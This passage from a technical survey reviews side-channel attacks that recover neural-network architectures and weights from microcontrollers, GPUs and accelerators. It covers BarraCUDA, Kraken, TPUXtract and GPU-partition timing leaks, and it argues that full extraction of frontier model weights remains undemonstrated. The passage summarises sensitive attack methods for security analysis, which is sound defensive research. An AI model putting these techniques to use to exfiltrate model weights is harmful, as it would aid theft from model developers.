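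*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) points out that this attack did not recover biases, the constants that many networks add to each neuron's total, or some of the settings of convolutional layers. It also says that weight extraction failed on the more advanced of the two microcontrollers. That contradicts Batina and colleagues, who report the digit and photograph results from that chip, and *TPUXtract* doesn't explain the discrepancy.

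### Designs from graphics cards

A graphics card does thousands of multiplications at once, so nobody can pick out single neurons in its signal. But the card finishes each step of the network before it starts the next, and different kinds of step draw power in different patterns. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recorded these patterns with a $3 magnetic sensor a few millimeters from the card's power cable.

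One neural network labelled each moment of the recording with the kind of step the card was performing, and others estimated the dimensions of each layer. A final calculation adjusted the estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input. To train the networks, Maia and colleagues ran 500 models of known design on their own card.

On an NVIDIA Titan V, the first network labelled 96.8 percent of the moments correctly. Three quarters of the test moments came from convolutional layers, which it recognized more than 99 percent of the time. It was much less accurate on rare, brief steps. For example, when it reported average pooling, which shrinks an image, it was right only 37 percent of the time. The estimated dimensions of convolutional layers were 96 to 97 percent accurate.

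Maia and colleagues reconstructed the sequence of steps perfectly for 40 of 64 test models. Across all 64, correcting the results would have meant adding, removing or changing about 12 steps for every 100 in the model. Since 40 models needed no corrections, the other 24 must have needed an average of about 31 per 100.

The results carried over well to a second card of the same model. Maia and colleagues trained on one GTX 1080, tested on another in a different computer, and got about 94.5 percent of the labels right. Training on different models of card worked less well, especially when the target card was older than the training cards. They also kept the software versions the same, which an attacker might not be able to do.

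Maia and colleagues then rebuilt seven well-known image networks from their recovered designs and compared them with the originals. The rebuilt ResNet-101 scored 91.91 percent and the original 91.58 percent. The rebuilt AlexNet, an older network, beat its original by 3.6 percentage points. Unlike the copies in the microcontroller result, these contained no stolen weights, and each was trained from scratch on the same data as its original. Someone who stole a frontier model's design this way would still need training data and the computing power to train a new model.

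Maia and colleagues found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not noticeably on the numbers the card was processing. A sensor that picks up only this signal therefore can't reveal weights, no matter how good the neural network interpreting it is.

### Designs from across a room, or through software

Liang and colleagues recorded a signal that follows the memory activity of an NVIDIA RTX 2080, using an antenna two meters away and, in some tests, behind a 16-centimeter drywall partition. They identified the main layers of two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, by looking at the traces rather than using a neural network, and estimated the layers' dimensions from how long each one took.

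They call the work preliminary and give no overall accuracy. Very short layers were hard to tell apart, and when the target network processed small images, the features of its layers disappeared. The attacker also needs a similar card to practice on and must assume that the designer chose common layer dimensions, because the time a layer takes doesn't always identify a single configuration.

*Peering Inside the Black Box*, a 2026 paper, increased the distance to six meters, again with some measurements through walls. Its attack, ModelSpy, uses a trained model to interpret the signal. On five high-end consumer graphics cards, it was 97.6 percent accurate at dividing the signal into layers and 94.0 percent accurate at estimating their settings. ModelSpy recovers only the architecture.

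An attacker who can run software on the target machine may not need a sensor. In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used the energy readings that ordinary processors make available to software. Earlier methods could not recover large networks from such infrequent readings, so Gao and colleagues trained a set of models to interpret them. They report high accuracy on thousands of architectures, including ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers. The approach worked about as well when they used changes in the processor's clock speed instead of energy readings. Their target was a cloud service that runs models for customers, a setting discussed in the section on shared servers.

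### Google's Edge TPU

A trained recognizer has trouble with designs unlike those in its training data. Kurian and colleagues avoided this problem by not training a recognizer. In their attack on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for phones and other small devices, they compared the chip's emissions with those it produced when running layers of known design. They made these comparison recordings during the attack, one layer at a time, so they could cover every configuration they considered possible.

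The attack recovered the layer settings of 18 published models with an average accuracy of 99.91 percent, the highest of any attack in this section. It made no errors on 14 of the models, and its errors on the other four were small, such as a count of 963 neurons for a layer that had 965.

The attack took about three hours per layer, so attacking the largest model, which has 242 layers, would take about 30 days. The attacker must also have physical access to the device, remove its cooling to get a probe close to the chip, and be able to run other models on it.

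The 99.91 percent figure also leaves out part of the design. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of several earlier layers, and the recordings don't directly show which ones. Kurian and colleagues assumed the attacker would guess these connections correctly. They found a way to identify some of them, but it requires setting the target model's weights to zero, and an attacker with that much control may have easier ways to steal the model.

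The Edge TPU uses about two watts and is a different product from the TPUs in Google's datacenters, so the result provides little evidence about the datacenter chips. Maia, Liang, Kurian and their colleagues mostly attacked networks that process images, and none of them tested a large language model.

Maia and colleagues note that a model's architecture is still useful to a thief, who can build a similar model and use it to find inputs that fool the original. But a thief who already has the weights would save little effort by recovering the architecture from a chip, because it is only a minor hurdle, according to RAND.

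### Weights from a small GPU

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first work to extract weights from a GPU through its physical emissions. It attacked NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. The eight earlier attacks on weights that the paper lists all targeted microcontrollers or FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure).

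The attack works because a chip can't add up all of a neuron's weighted inputs at once, so it keeps a running total. Suppose the first two inputs are 4 and 2, and the attacker knows that the first weight is 3. The total starts at 12. If the second weight is 1, the total becomes 14, and if it is 5, the total becomes 22. The attacker can test which total fits the chip's emissions and then move on to the third weight. Horvath and colleagues used correlation to distinguish about 35,000 possible values for each 16-bit weight.

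On the Jetson Nano, the researchers report extracting 9,564 weights and biases from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image network with millions of parameters. Recording took ten days, and no weight needed more than 20 million traces. Preparing the recordings took another day or two. The analysis took about six minutes per weight, or roughly 40 days for all 9,564 on a single machine, though an attacker could divide this work among many machines. The paper plots results for only a few weights, and in one place describes the experiment as extracting a single kernel, a small group of weights, so it is unclear how thoroughly the researchers checked the rest.

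The Jetson Orin Nano is a newer board with eight times as many processing cores. The attack needed fewer traces on this board, about 300,000 for a typical weight and at most 3 million, partly because the weights had only 8 bits. But Horvath and colleagues extracted only 316 weights, all from the first layer. In later layers, each running total depends on four unknown weights, which leaves about 4.3 billion combinations to test instead of 256.

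These results depended on favorable conditions. The attacker had to know the architecture and the inputs, practice on an identical board, remove the heat sink and put a probe beside the target. For some of the tests on the Orin Nano, the attacker also had to choose the inputs. The network's weights were random rather than trained, so the experiment measured how well the attack reads values but did not copy a useful model.

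Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to extract the whole network, but they estimate that a well-funded company or state would have enough. The next section examines the obstacles. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access to the boards.

Several of these researchers suggest defenses that change how the chip computes. It could do the multiplications in a random order, so that the attacker doesn't know which weight is in use, or it could use masking, as some encryption chips do. Batina and colleagues warn that both methods slow the chip, and that masking could slow it substantially.

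### The units that large models use

BarraCUDA targeted a GPU's general-purpose cores. Large models rely mainly on Tensor Cores, separate units that are much faster and multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Multiplying in blocks also makes them harder to attack, because more calculations overlap in the signal.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from Tensor Cores for the first time. They placed a probe at the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano running a network with only two layers, and recovered all 288 weights of the first layer but did not attack the second. They again used correlation, but improved the predictions by accounting for the fact that the chip multiplies the same weight by many different inputs at the same moment. Combining several such moments further reduced the number of traces needed, to about 10,000 for one weight.

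It is hard to say how much Kraken improves on BarraCUDA. The Kraken paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts this with the millions it says BarraCUDA needed. But BarraCUDA's own average on the Orin Nano was about 300,000. The clearer advance is that Kraken succeeded on a harder target, since the chip was also running at a higher clock speed.

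The attacker in these tests chose the inputs so that only one unknown weight affected each result. Horvath and colleagues write that this won't work on a large language model. Such a model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, so a user can choose the words but not the numbers that reach the first set of weights.

### A language model behind glass

Kraken also measured a language model, Meta's open Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion weights. The model ran on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card. The antenna was first placed 25 centimeters from the chip and later 100 centimeters away, with a pane of glass in between. The measurements did not require opening or modifying the card.

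The researchers first tested for leakage by comparing recordings in which one weight stayed fixed with recordings in which they changed it at random. With 300,000 traces, the two sets were statistically different, so some information about the weight had reached the antenna. This test detects a leak but doesn't reveal the weight's value, and an attacker couldn't run it on a stolen signal because it requires changing the model. The recordings also clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated, which is similar to what an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted traffic.

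The researchers then tried to recover actual weights from 100 centimeters away. They chose one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before each one. That left 5,106 possible values for each weight, which the attack ranked from most to least likely. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

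An attacker who always picked the top value would therefore have got one of the three weights right. The rankings are far better than chance, since a random ranking would put the correct value in the top twelve about once in 425 attempts. But Horvath and colleagues present these weights as examples and don't say how many others they tried, so the success rate for a typical weight is unknown. In a real attack, a wrong choice would also spoil the predictions for later weights, because each prediction builds on the earlier ones.

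They call the measurement a proof of concept and say exploiting the leak is "not yet practical". Distance and the glass both seem to have weakened the signal. At 25 centimeters without glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million at 100 centimeters.

Horvath and colleagues argue that some thieves would need only a small share of a model's weights. Many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller number of additional weights. For a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, which has about 4.2 million weights, a typical LoRA setting might train about 33,000. An attacker who has the open model would need only those. The researchers did not attempt to extract LoRA weights, and the argument doesn't apply to a frontier model whose weights are all secret.

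The table compares the conditions and results of the main experiments.

| Attack | Target chip | Model | Distance | Attacker's assumed knowledge and access | What was recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI NN (Batina and colleagues) | Two microcontrollers | Up to about 279,000 weights | At the chip, packaging removed | Inputs | Architecture, approximate weights and a working copy |
| Magnetic sensor (Maia and colleagues) | NVIDIA desktop GPUs | Up to 514 steps | Millimeters from the power cable | Size of the inputs, same model of GPU for practice | Architecture, with the exact steps for 40 of 64 models |
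| Clairvoyance (Liang and colleagues) | NVIDIA RTX 2080 | VGG16 and ResNet18 | 2 meters, also through a wall | Similar GPU for practice, common layer dimensions | Main layers and their estimated dimensions |
| DeepTheft (Gao and colleagues) | General-purpose processors | Up to 152 layers | No sensor | Software access to the processor's energy readings | Architecture |
| TPUXtract (Kurian and colleagues) | Google Edge TPU | 28 to 242 layers | At the chip | Control of the device, connections between branches | Layer settings, 99.91% accurate |
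| BarraCUDA (Horvath and colleagues) | NVIDIA Jetson Nano | Millions of weights | Beside the chip, heat sink removed | Architecture, inputs, identical board | 9,564 weights and biases |
| BarraCUDA (Horvath and colleagues) | NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | Millions of weights | Beside the chip, heat sink removed | Architecture, chosen inputs, identical board | 316 weights |
| Kraken, near field (Horvath and colleagues) | NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | Two layers | At the chip | Architecture, chosen inputs | All 288 weights of the first layer |
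| Kraken, far field (Horvath and colleagues) | NVIDIA RTX 4090 | About 1 billion weights | 100 centimeters, through glass | Architecture, inputs, the seven preceding weights | One weight exactly, two others narrowed down |

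## Why full weight extraction remains undemonstrated

Nobody has published an attack that recovers all the weights of a deep, trained network from a GPU's emissions. Batina and colleagues made complete copies only of small networks on microcontrollers, and BarraCUDA and Kraken did not go beyond a network's second layer. More time and money would be enough to copy a whole model only if the methods that work on the first few weights also work on the rest.

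### The case for scaling up

Researchers keep demonstrating attacks on small numbers of weights. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one weight from a microcontroller's power draw, succeeding 99 percent of the time with 171 traces. The network had only 67 weights, and they targeted the first, which is the easiest because the attacker chooses the input that this weight multiplies. They also practiced on the board they attacked, and they leave deeper layers to future work.

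The argument that such results will scale to a whole model has four premises:

1. A chip's signal depends on every weight it uses, so every weight leaks something.
2. An attacker who knows some of the weights can calculate the numbers that the next weights multiply, and then repeat the same test on those.
3. One set of recordings covers all the weights, because the chip uses them each time it runs the model. A larger model therefore doesn't require more traces.
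4. The remaining calculation grows only in proportion to the number of weights, so an attacker with enough computers can finish it.

Batina and colleagues made most of this argument in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), an early version of their microcontroller study. They wrote that the attack "scales linearly with the size of the network" and that the same traces can be used for different layers. They also wrote that weights can be easier targets than cryptographic keys, because a weight, unlike a key, is still useful when slightly wrong. The deepest network in that version had three hidden layers, with 16 neurons in all. In the BarraCUDA paper, Horvath and colleagues likewise expected that the number of traces "should not increase" as the attack moved to further layers, which left computing power as the main obstacle.

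Experiments have confirmed that individual weights leak, but until 2026 nobody had tested whether an attacker could use the same recordings to recover the weights in every layer of a realistic trained network. An attacker who can't do this won't succeed by adding more computers.

### A simulated attacker with perfect measurements

Qaiss and colleagues published such a test in November 2026. Three of them had also worked on BarraCUDA and Kraken, so the doubts come partly from people who built the strongest attacks.

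The experiment used simulated measurements instead of recordings from a real chip. For every weight, the simulation gave the attacker a noise-free reading of the leakage from the neuron's running total, either the number of 1s in the total's binary form or the number of bits that had changed since the previous total. The attacker also knew the network's architecture. Any failure therefore had to come from the way networks compute or from how little such a reading reveals, not from poor equipment.

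The attacker then worked through the network from the first weight to the last, using the weights already recovered, including any wrong ones. Earlier studies had avoided relying on wrong weights. When Qaiss and colleagues reproduced BarraCUDA's method, for example, they supplied the correct preceding weights at each step, as the original researchers had done.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
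|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | Counted as 1 | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The AES figure is for recovering the exact key, while the network figures are for making a copy that classifies images as accurately as the original. Making an exact copy is much harder. Even 150,000 perfect traces were not enough to recover every weight of the smallest network.

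A model's depth seems to matter more than its size in how hard it is to copy. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers, and an attack using ten times as many traces failed to copy it. That attack reached the second-to-last layer, so more traces might have been enough.

Qaiss and colleagues describe the number of traces needed as growing exponentially with depth, but their evidence for an exact rule is weak. In VGG-11, the second layer required 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the requirement had kept doubling, the eleventh layer would have needed about 300,000, yet 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network. The results clearly contradict the premise that further layers need no extra traces.

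### Adding realistic noise

Noise makes the task far harder. When the typical random error was four times as large as the effect of a single bit, Qaiss and colleagues needed about 200,000 traces for the small network instead of 5,000. At eight times they needed about 400,000, and at sixteen times 800,000 were not enough.

The noise in the BarraCUDA measurements was estimated at about 850 times the effect of one bit. Fillo and colleagues measured noise of only two to three times that effect on their microcontroller, which helps explain why a few hundred traces were enough there.

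Qaiss and colleagues arrived at 850 by simulating BarraCUDA's conditions, with random weights and the correct preceding values supplied, and adjusting the noise until the results were consistent with those of the real attack. With 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered 86 percent of the first layer's weights exactly and 76 percent of those it tried in the second. They then attacked a trained version of the same network, using real images and letting mistakes carry forward. This attack recovered 34 percent of the first layer and less than 2 percent of the second. So even the first layer would need more than ten million traces, and it is unclear how many more.

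Mohammadi and colleagues estimate that BarraCUDA recorded about 15 million traces in ten days, so an attacker with a probe on the chip could realistically record 12 million. Under Kocher's rule, the number of traces needed grows with the square of the noise. Going from noise level 4 to level 850 would therefore raise the requirement for the whole small network from 200,000 traces to about 9 billion, which would take about 16 years to record at BarraCUDA's speed. This estimate is rough, because the simulated requirement only doubled between levels 4 and 8, when under the rule it would have quadrupled.

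### Rounding makes different weights look alike

The 16-bit numbers in these simulations hold only about three significant digits. In an invented example, a chip keeps exactly three digits, the input is 2, and the attacker wants to know whether the weight is 1.21 or 1.22. The chip adds the product, either 2.42 or 2.44, to the running total.

| Total so far | New total if the weight is 1.21 | New total if the weight is 1.22 |
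|---|---|---|
| 3.15 | 5.57 | 5.59 |
| 315 | 317.42, stored as 317 | 317.44, stored as 317 |

The two weights produce different results when the total is small, but when it is large, the chip stores 317 for both, and the attacker cannot distinguish them by measuring that number. With an input of 30, however, the chip would store 351 for one weight and 352 for the other. The attacker therefore needs recordings with many different inputs, in the hope that some will separate the candidates.

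Running totals tend to grow as the chip adds more products, so the later weights in a long sum are harder to recover. Qaiss and colleagues found that the closest wrong candidate produced the same total about half the time for the second weight in a sum, and almost every time toward the end of the longest sums. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18, a single sum can have 4,608 products. Ciphers don't have this problem, because they use exact whole numbers and are designed so that a small change in the key alters the result unpredictably.

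Developers can't count on rounding as a defense, because it may protect large language models less than it protected these networks. In the Kraken experiment, Horvath and colleagues found that the graphics card running Llama 3.2 kept its totals as 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven digits. Far fewer weights should look identical at that precision. But each total on that card combined eight weights, so an attacker would have many more combinations to consider. Qaiss and colleagues also accept that models that compute with whole numbers might be easier to attack, but they did not test this.

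### Data vary less in deeper layers

The correlation test compares what happens with different inputs, so it fails if the inputs hardly vary. A cipher scrambles its data until they look random, whereas an image classifier discards the differences between thousands of cat pictures to reach the single answer "cat". In the later layers, a weight may therefore receive only a few distinct inputs, many of them zero. In the rounding example, an attacker who only ever sees an input of 2 and a total of 315 could not learn which weight is right, however many recordings they made.

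This also makes experiments on untrained networks a poor guide. Qaiss and colleagues attacked two networks that, like BarraCUDA's target, had random weights. They recovered no weights correctly from about the fourth or fifth layer onward, even with 10,000 perfect traces. In one network the numbers grew too large for the 16-bit format, and in the other they shrank toward zero. The attack reached much deeper layers in a trained network, and it worked better with real photographs than with random inputs.

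Nobody has repeated this test on a language model. These classifiers had only ten categories, whereas a language model has many thousands of possible output tokens, so its last layers might keep more variety. That would make depth less of a problem, but it would not reduce the noise.

### Approximate copies

The copies made by Batina and colleagues worked even though their weights were slightly wrong, as did the copies in the simulation. With 5,000 traces, the copy of the small network matched the original's accuracy of about 84 percent. The copy was also as useful as the original itself for designing images that fool the original.

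The same rounding that hides the weights also helps the copy work, because a small error in one weight often disappears when the chip rounds a later total. Many networks also replace negative totals with zero, which removes any error in them. In some runs, the attack made a more serious mistake by reversing the sign of all the weights behind one of the ten categories, so the copy consistently got that category wrong. A few labelled images were enough to find and correct this.

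Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, come closest to copying a whole network of realistic size. They used a microcontroller's emissions only to learn whether a neuron was on or off, then calculated the weights from the inputs at which it switched. Their copy of a network with 1.7 million weights gave the same answer as the original for 93.2 percent of test images. Their copy of a network with more layers but only 5,234 weights did so for 88.4 percent.

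However, these results assume that every reading is correct. In the measurements, a single trace gave the right answer 85.9 percent of the time. Finding one switching point takes about 40 readings, all of which must be right, so with one trace per reading only 0.2 percent of the points would be correct. With 13 traces per reading, 96 percent would be correct. The larger network took about 67 million queries on the assumption that every reading was correct, so using 13 traces for each would raise the total to about 870 million queries.

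Errors also grew with depth. In the network with 5,234 weights, the largest error rose from about 0.000002 in the first layer to about 0.05 in the last hidden layer. Coqueret and colleagues leave open whether the method could work on GPUs, which process many neurons at once.

An attacker can also combine a few stolen layers with ordinary training. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, and they needed fewer labelled images when they had recovered more layers. Coqueret and colleagues cite a similar 2021 attack that copied ResNet-34 and VGG-11. It read some of the weights' bits by causing memory errors, which is tampering rather than a side channel, and used training to fill in the rest.

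Retraining a frontier model costs a thief much of the money that stealing the weights was meant to save. Someone with the data and computing power to retrain most of a large model could also train a new model on the original's answers, without physical access to the chip.

An approximate copy is easier to extract than an exact one, but the trace counts for the three networks already reflect this. Even 200,000 perfect traces did not yield a working copy of ResNet-18. It is unknown how precise a copy of a language model would have to be. Horvath and colleagues note that developers often run models with weights rounded to as few as 4 bits, so a thief could probably tolerate some error, but nobody has tested a language model with the kinds of errors these attacks produce.

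### Fine-tuned versions of public models

The Kraken paper argues that a thief who has the open model needs only the small set of weights added by LoRA. This is a reasonable objection to arguments based on the number of weights, but a weaker one to arguments based on depth. A company can add LoRA weights throughout a model, so the thief may still have to recover some from deep layers, where Qaiss and colleagues had the most difficulty. However, the thief would already know most of each layer, and their simulation did not cover that case, so the objection remains untested.

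Recovering each weight also takes a lot of computation. Horvath and colleagues estimate that finding one weight in Llama 3.2 could mean checking up to 2^44 combinations, or about 18 trillion. They consider that feasible for a well-equipped attacker who needs only a small set of weights. But their method requires the attacker to hold part of the calculation constant, and they concede this may be impractical in a language model, where a user controls only the input text.

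If the base model is secret, as with a frontier model, the thief would have to extract it as well, unless an earlier theft had already exposed it.

### From ResNet-18 to a frontier model

Qaiss and colleagues compare their targets with two older language models. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 16,000 times as many as ResNet-18, and Google's PaLM has 540 billion, about 49,000 times as many. GPT-3 has 96 layers and PaLM has 118, each with several sets of weights. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that their techniques are unlikely to scale to such models.

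Whether a state could afford the computation depends on how many traces each weight requires. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 used 200,000 traces per weight and took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth more than $5,000. At the same cost per weight, attacking a model with a trillion weights would cost about $470 million, which is within the $1 billion budget that RAND assumes for its most capable attackers. At 12.24 million traces per weight, which were not enough for a first layer under realistic noise, the cost would be about $29 billion.

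Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University who works on weight recovery, similarly concluded in *Spilling the Neural Tea*, an April 2026 article on the blog Computer Architecture Today, that no existing side channel can "scalably and predictably recover model parameter information" at the scale of language models. He wrote that complete recovery may be too ambitious even for a smaller image model, and recommended that researchers aim instead for a copy that behaves like the original. General facts about the weights, such as how many are zero or how many bits each one has, could help them train the copy. Such training usually assumes that the attacker has part of the original training data, which Rakin considers unrealistic in many cases. The article gives his interpretation of published work and reports no new experiments.

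Secret research could be ahead of published work, as it once was on compromising emissions, and a state agency may well have better sensors than a university. Better sensors would reduce noise, the largest obstacle in the published attacks. They would not be enough on their own, because the simulated attacker had no noise and still could not copy ResNet-18 with 200,000 traces.

The simulation does not set a limit for every possible attack, though. The simulated attacker had perfect readings, but only of how many bits were 1 or had changed, and analyzed them only by correlation. An agency that could measure more, or analyze the readings better, might get further. Qaiss and colleagues write that practical extraction of full models will require new techniques. An agency able to get measuring equipment close to a server might still find it easier to steal the key that decrypts the weights.

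## Shared servers, distance and shielding in datacenters

Researchers carried out all the physical attacks on models described so far in laboratories rather than working datacenters, measuring microcontrollers, small development boards and single graphics cards. A frontier model runs on racks of accelerators in a guarded building, where many chips work at once on many users' requests. These conditions should make physical measurement much harder, but researchers have tested few of them. They have done far more work on attackers who rent computing time on the same machine as their target and never enter the building.

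### Getting close to the chip

Outsiders who may handle an accelerator include repair technicians, the staff of a colocation company (which houses other companies' servers), and the suppliers who build and ship it. A short visit would not be enough for the published attacks on weights. BarraCUDA took ten days of recording with the heat sink removed and a probe beside the chip. Without its heat sink, a datacenter GPU at full load would probably overheat, and someone would notice. Kraken left the card intact, but its antenna was always within a meter of it. A technician could more realistically target a key, because the device used against confidential computing fits between a memory module and its socket and can be removed afterwards.

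Suppliers reach the hardware before any guard does. One answer is to inspect a random sample of machines, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a US research organization concerned with AI risk. Its study deals with international agreements on AI, under which inspectors would check that a datacenter's owner isn't secretly breaking the rules. If someone has tampered with a share p of the machines, and an inspection always finds the fault, then checking n machines catches at least one with this probability:

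1 − (1 − p)^n

Inspecting 50 machines would find at least one affected machine about 92 percent of the time if 5 percent of machines were affected, but only 5 percent of the time if one in 1,000 were. Sampling is a much weaker defense against weight theft than against a large secret project, because the project needs many machines and a thief may need only one.

Official guidance on this part of the problem is still to come. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers the computing environment and leaves the site, building, supply chain and staff to a related project.

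### Many chips, mixed requests and distance

There seem to be no published measurements of how well an attacker could pick out one accelerator in a full rack. The NVIDIA racks that MIRI uses as its example hold 72 GPUs. If signals from the other 71 are as strong at the antenna as the target's and unrelated to it, the noise power is about 72 times that of a single chip, and under Kocher's rule the attacker needs about 72 times as many traces. The NSA relied on the same effect when it told stations to run at least ten teletypewriters at once.

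Real racks may be even harder to read, because chips that serve one model often work in step on different parts of the same layer, so their signals overlap and look alike. A probe right beside one chip would avoid most of this overlap, but it would record only that chip's share of the weights. If a model were spread over 72 chips, the attacker would have to repeat the whole attack on each one.

Servers also batch requests from many users together. The correlation test works only if the attacker knows the numbers that a weight multiplies. Kraken used the many inputs that one weight multiplies at the same moment, but the researchers knew all of them. An attacker who sends one request in a batch of 32 doesn't know the other 31, which would act as noise. This is also an inference, since nobody has published an attack on weights under such conditions.

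The measured evidence on batches and background activity comes from timing attacks. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) worked out the length of a language model's answers from another part of the same GPU. They explain that with a larger batch, an attacker could see a set of answer lengths but could not reliably match them to prompts. They also ran other jobs on the GPU while sending data through their own test channel, and its capacity fell by about half, from 1.57 to 0.77 kilobits per second, with two busy neighbors.

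Distance has been tested slightly more. Kraken's antenna worked better at 25 centimeters than at 100, and ModelSpy recovered architectures from six meters, but neither experiment involved a rack or a datacenter wall. In open air, beyond the immediate surroundings of the chip, a radio signal's strength is inversely proportional to distance, so an attacker ten times as far away needs about 100 times as many traces if the background noise stays the same. Moving Kraken's antenna from 1 meter to 30 would raise the number of traces needed for the same result from 2 million to about 1.8 billion, even without walls. Recording those would take more than three years at BarraCUDA's speed, and the 2 million traces identified only one of three weights.

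### Power meters that software can read

If a processor measures its own power use, an attacker can use those measurements instead of a probe. Intel's chips contain a meter that helps them stay within limits on power and heat, and on Linux any program could once read it. In *PLATYPUS* (2020), Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used these readings to recover AES keys from the operating system and from SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive programs. The meter updates too slowly to measure a single encryption, so they collected readings over a huge number of encryptions and applied correlation power analysis. The attack took 26 hours on a quiet machine and 277 hours under realistic conditions.

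Linux then stopped ordinary programs from reading the power meter. Attackers who control the operating system could still read it, and SGX is supposed to protect against them too. eeNews Europe's *Tool attacks Intel chips via power meter* describes Intel's response, an update that makes the chip report an estimate instead of a real measurement whenever SGX is enabled. Tests by Lipp and colleagues help explain why this should work. On an older chip that only estimated its power use, they could tell instructions apart, but not the data.

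Hiding the power meter doesn't hide other signals that depend on power, such as a processor's clock speed. DeepTheft could also recover architectures from changes in clock speed, and two years after PLATYPUS, the Hertzbleed attack showed that such changes can be visible from another computer. A processor that draws too much power slows down, so data that need more power can take longer to process. In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues used this to extract a full key from SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, by timing the replies. They had to send messages chosen so that one bit of the key determined whether thousands of operations used high or low power.

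Intel listed all its processors as affected, and AMD listed several, including server models, according to the researchers' page *Hertzbleed Attack*. Neither company changed its processors' microcode. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD Hertzbleed CPU Vulnerability Uses Boost Speed to Steal Crypto* reports that Intel instead relied on changes to vulnerable software. Turning off the feature that raises the clock speed blocks some attacks but greatly reduces performance.

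GPUs have power meters too. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read the power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40, a datacenter GPU, from an account with no special rights. Convolutional networks trained on these readings identified a model's family with an average accuracy of over 89 percent. The networks also identified the number of layers and attention heads correctly every time, but only among configurations they had seen in training. NVIDIA responded that operators should turn such readings off when they divide a GPU between customers or use confidential computing.

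In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a program confined to one small part of an A100 GPU could read the power use of the whole device. In a related test, they tried to infer users' ages from power readings. Some recent language models compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size set of numbers, which influences which parts of the model later requests activate and therefore how much power they use. For 60 people in a synthetic dataset, the estimates were off by an average of 9.64 years, compared with 11.33 years for guessing the median age every time. The attack also required a service that allowed repeated requests to the victim's stored session.

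A meter that gives a few readings per second is much too coarse to show individual weights, because a datacenter GPU does trillions of multiplications between readings. PLATYPUS overcame a similar limit because the machine used the same small key repeatedly. A model uses billions of different weights in quick succession, and no published attack has separated them this way.

### Other customers on the same machine

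Customers can share datacenter GPUs by taking turns on one GPU, by each using a partition of it, or by each using a whole GPU in the same server. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) creates partitions by dividing one GPU's cores, cache and memory into as many as seven parts. Researchers have found leaks in all three arrangements.

When programs take turns on a GPU, information can leak because each program affects how the GPU behaves for the next one. Mohammadi and colleagues describe Leaky DNN, an attack that used delays during these switches to recover details of a model's architecture. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues studied timing differences caused by the schedule itself. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) carried out the first such attacks between virtual machines on a cloud GPU. The victims were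 browsing the web or playing a game.

Partitions are meant to prevent this. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) found leaks through parts of the GPU that MIG doesn't divide. *Behind Bars* found one in the cache, even though MIG divides it. Certain operations in one partition slightly delay memory access in the others, and a language model triggers these operations whenever it starts a new step of its calculation. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examined NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. All its partitions share the mechanism that moves data between CPU and GPU memory, so one customer's activity delays another's.

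Even a separate GPU doesn't isolate a customer completely. Earlier attacks from one GPU to another relied on access to the victim's GPU memory, which a protected H100 may block, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). The attack in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) needed no such access. The attacker timed its own use of the server's main memory, which slowed down when a model on another GPU was writing to that memory.

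| Study | What attacker and victim shared | What the attacker learned | Fix or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | One GPU, in turns | Web page the victim visited, up to 91% accurate | NVIDIA: not a bug, but newer GPUs will isolate customers better |
| Gu, Levine and colleagues | One H100, separate partitions | Which of 20 language models was running, about 94%; exact length of answers, 97.4% | Researchers propose decoy activity or fewer, longer steps |
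| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | One GH200, separate partitions | Which of 20 language models was running, up to 94%; number of tokens, with an average error of 4.6 | NVIDIA: not a security issue; researchers propose separate counters and drivers |
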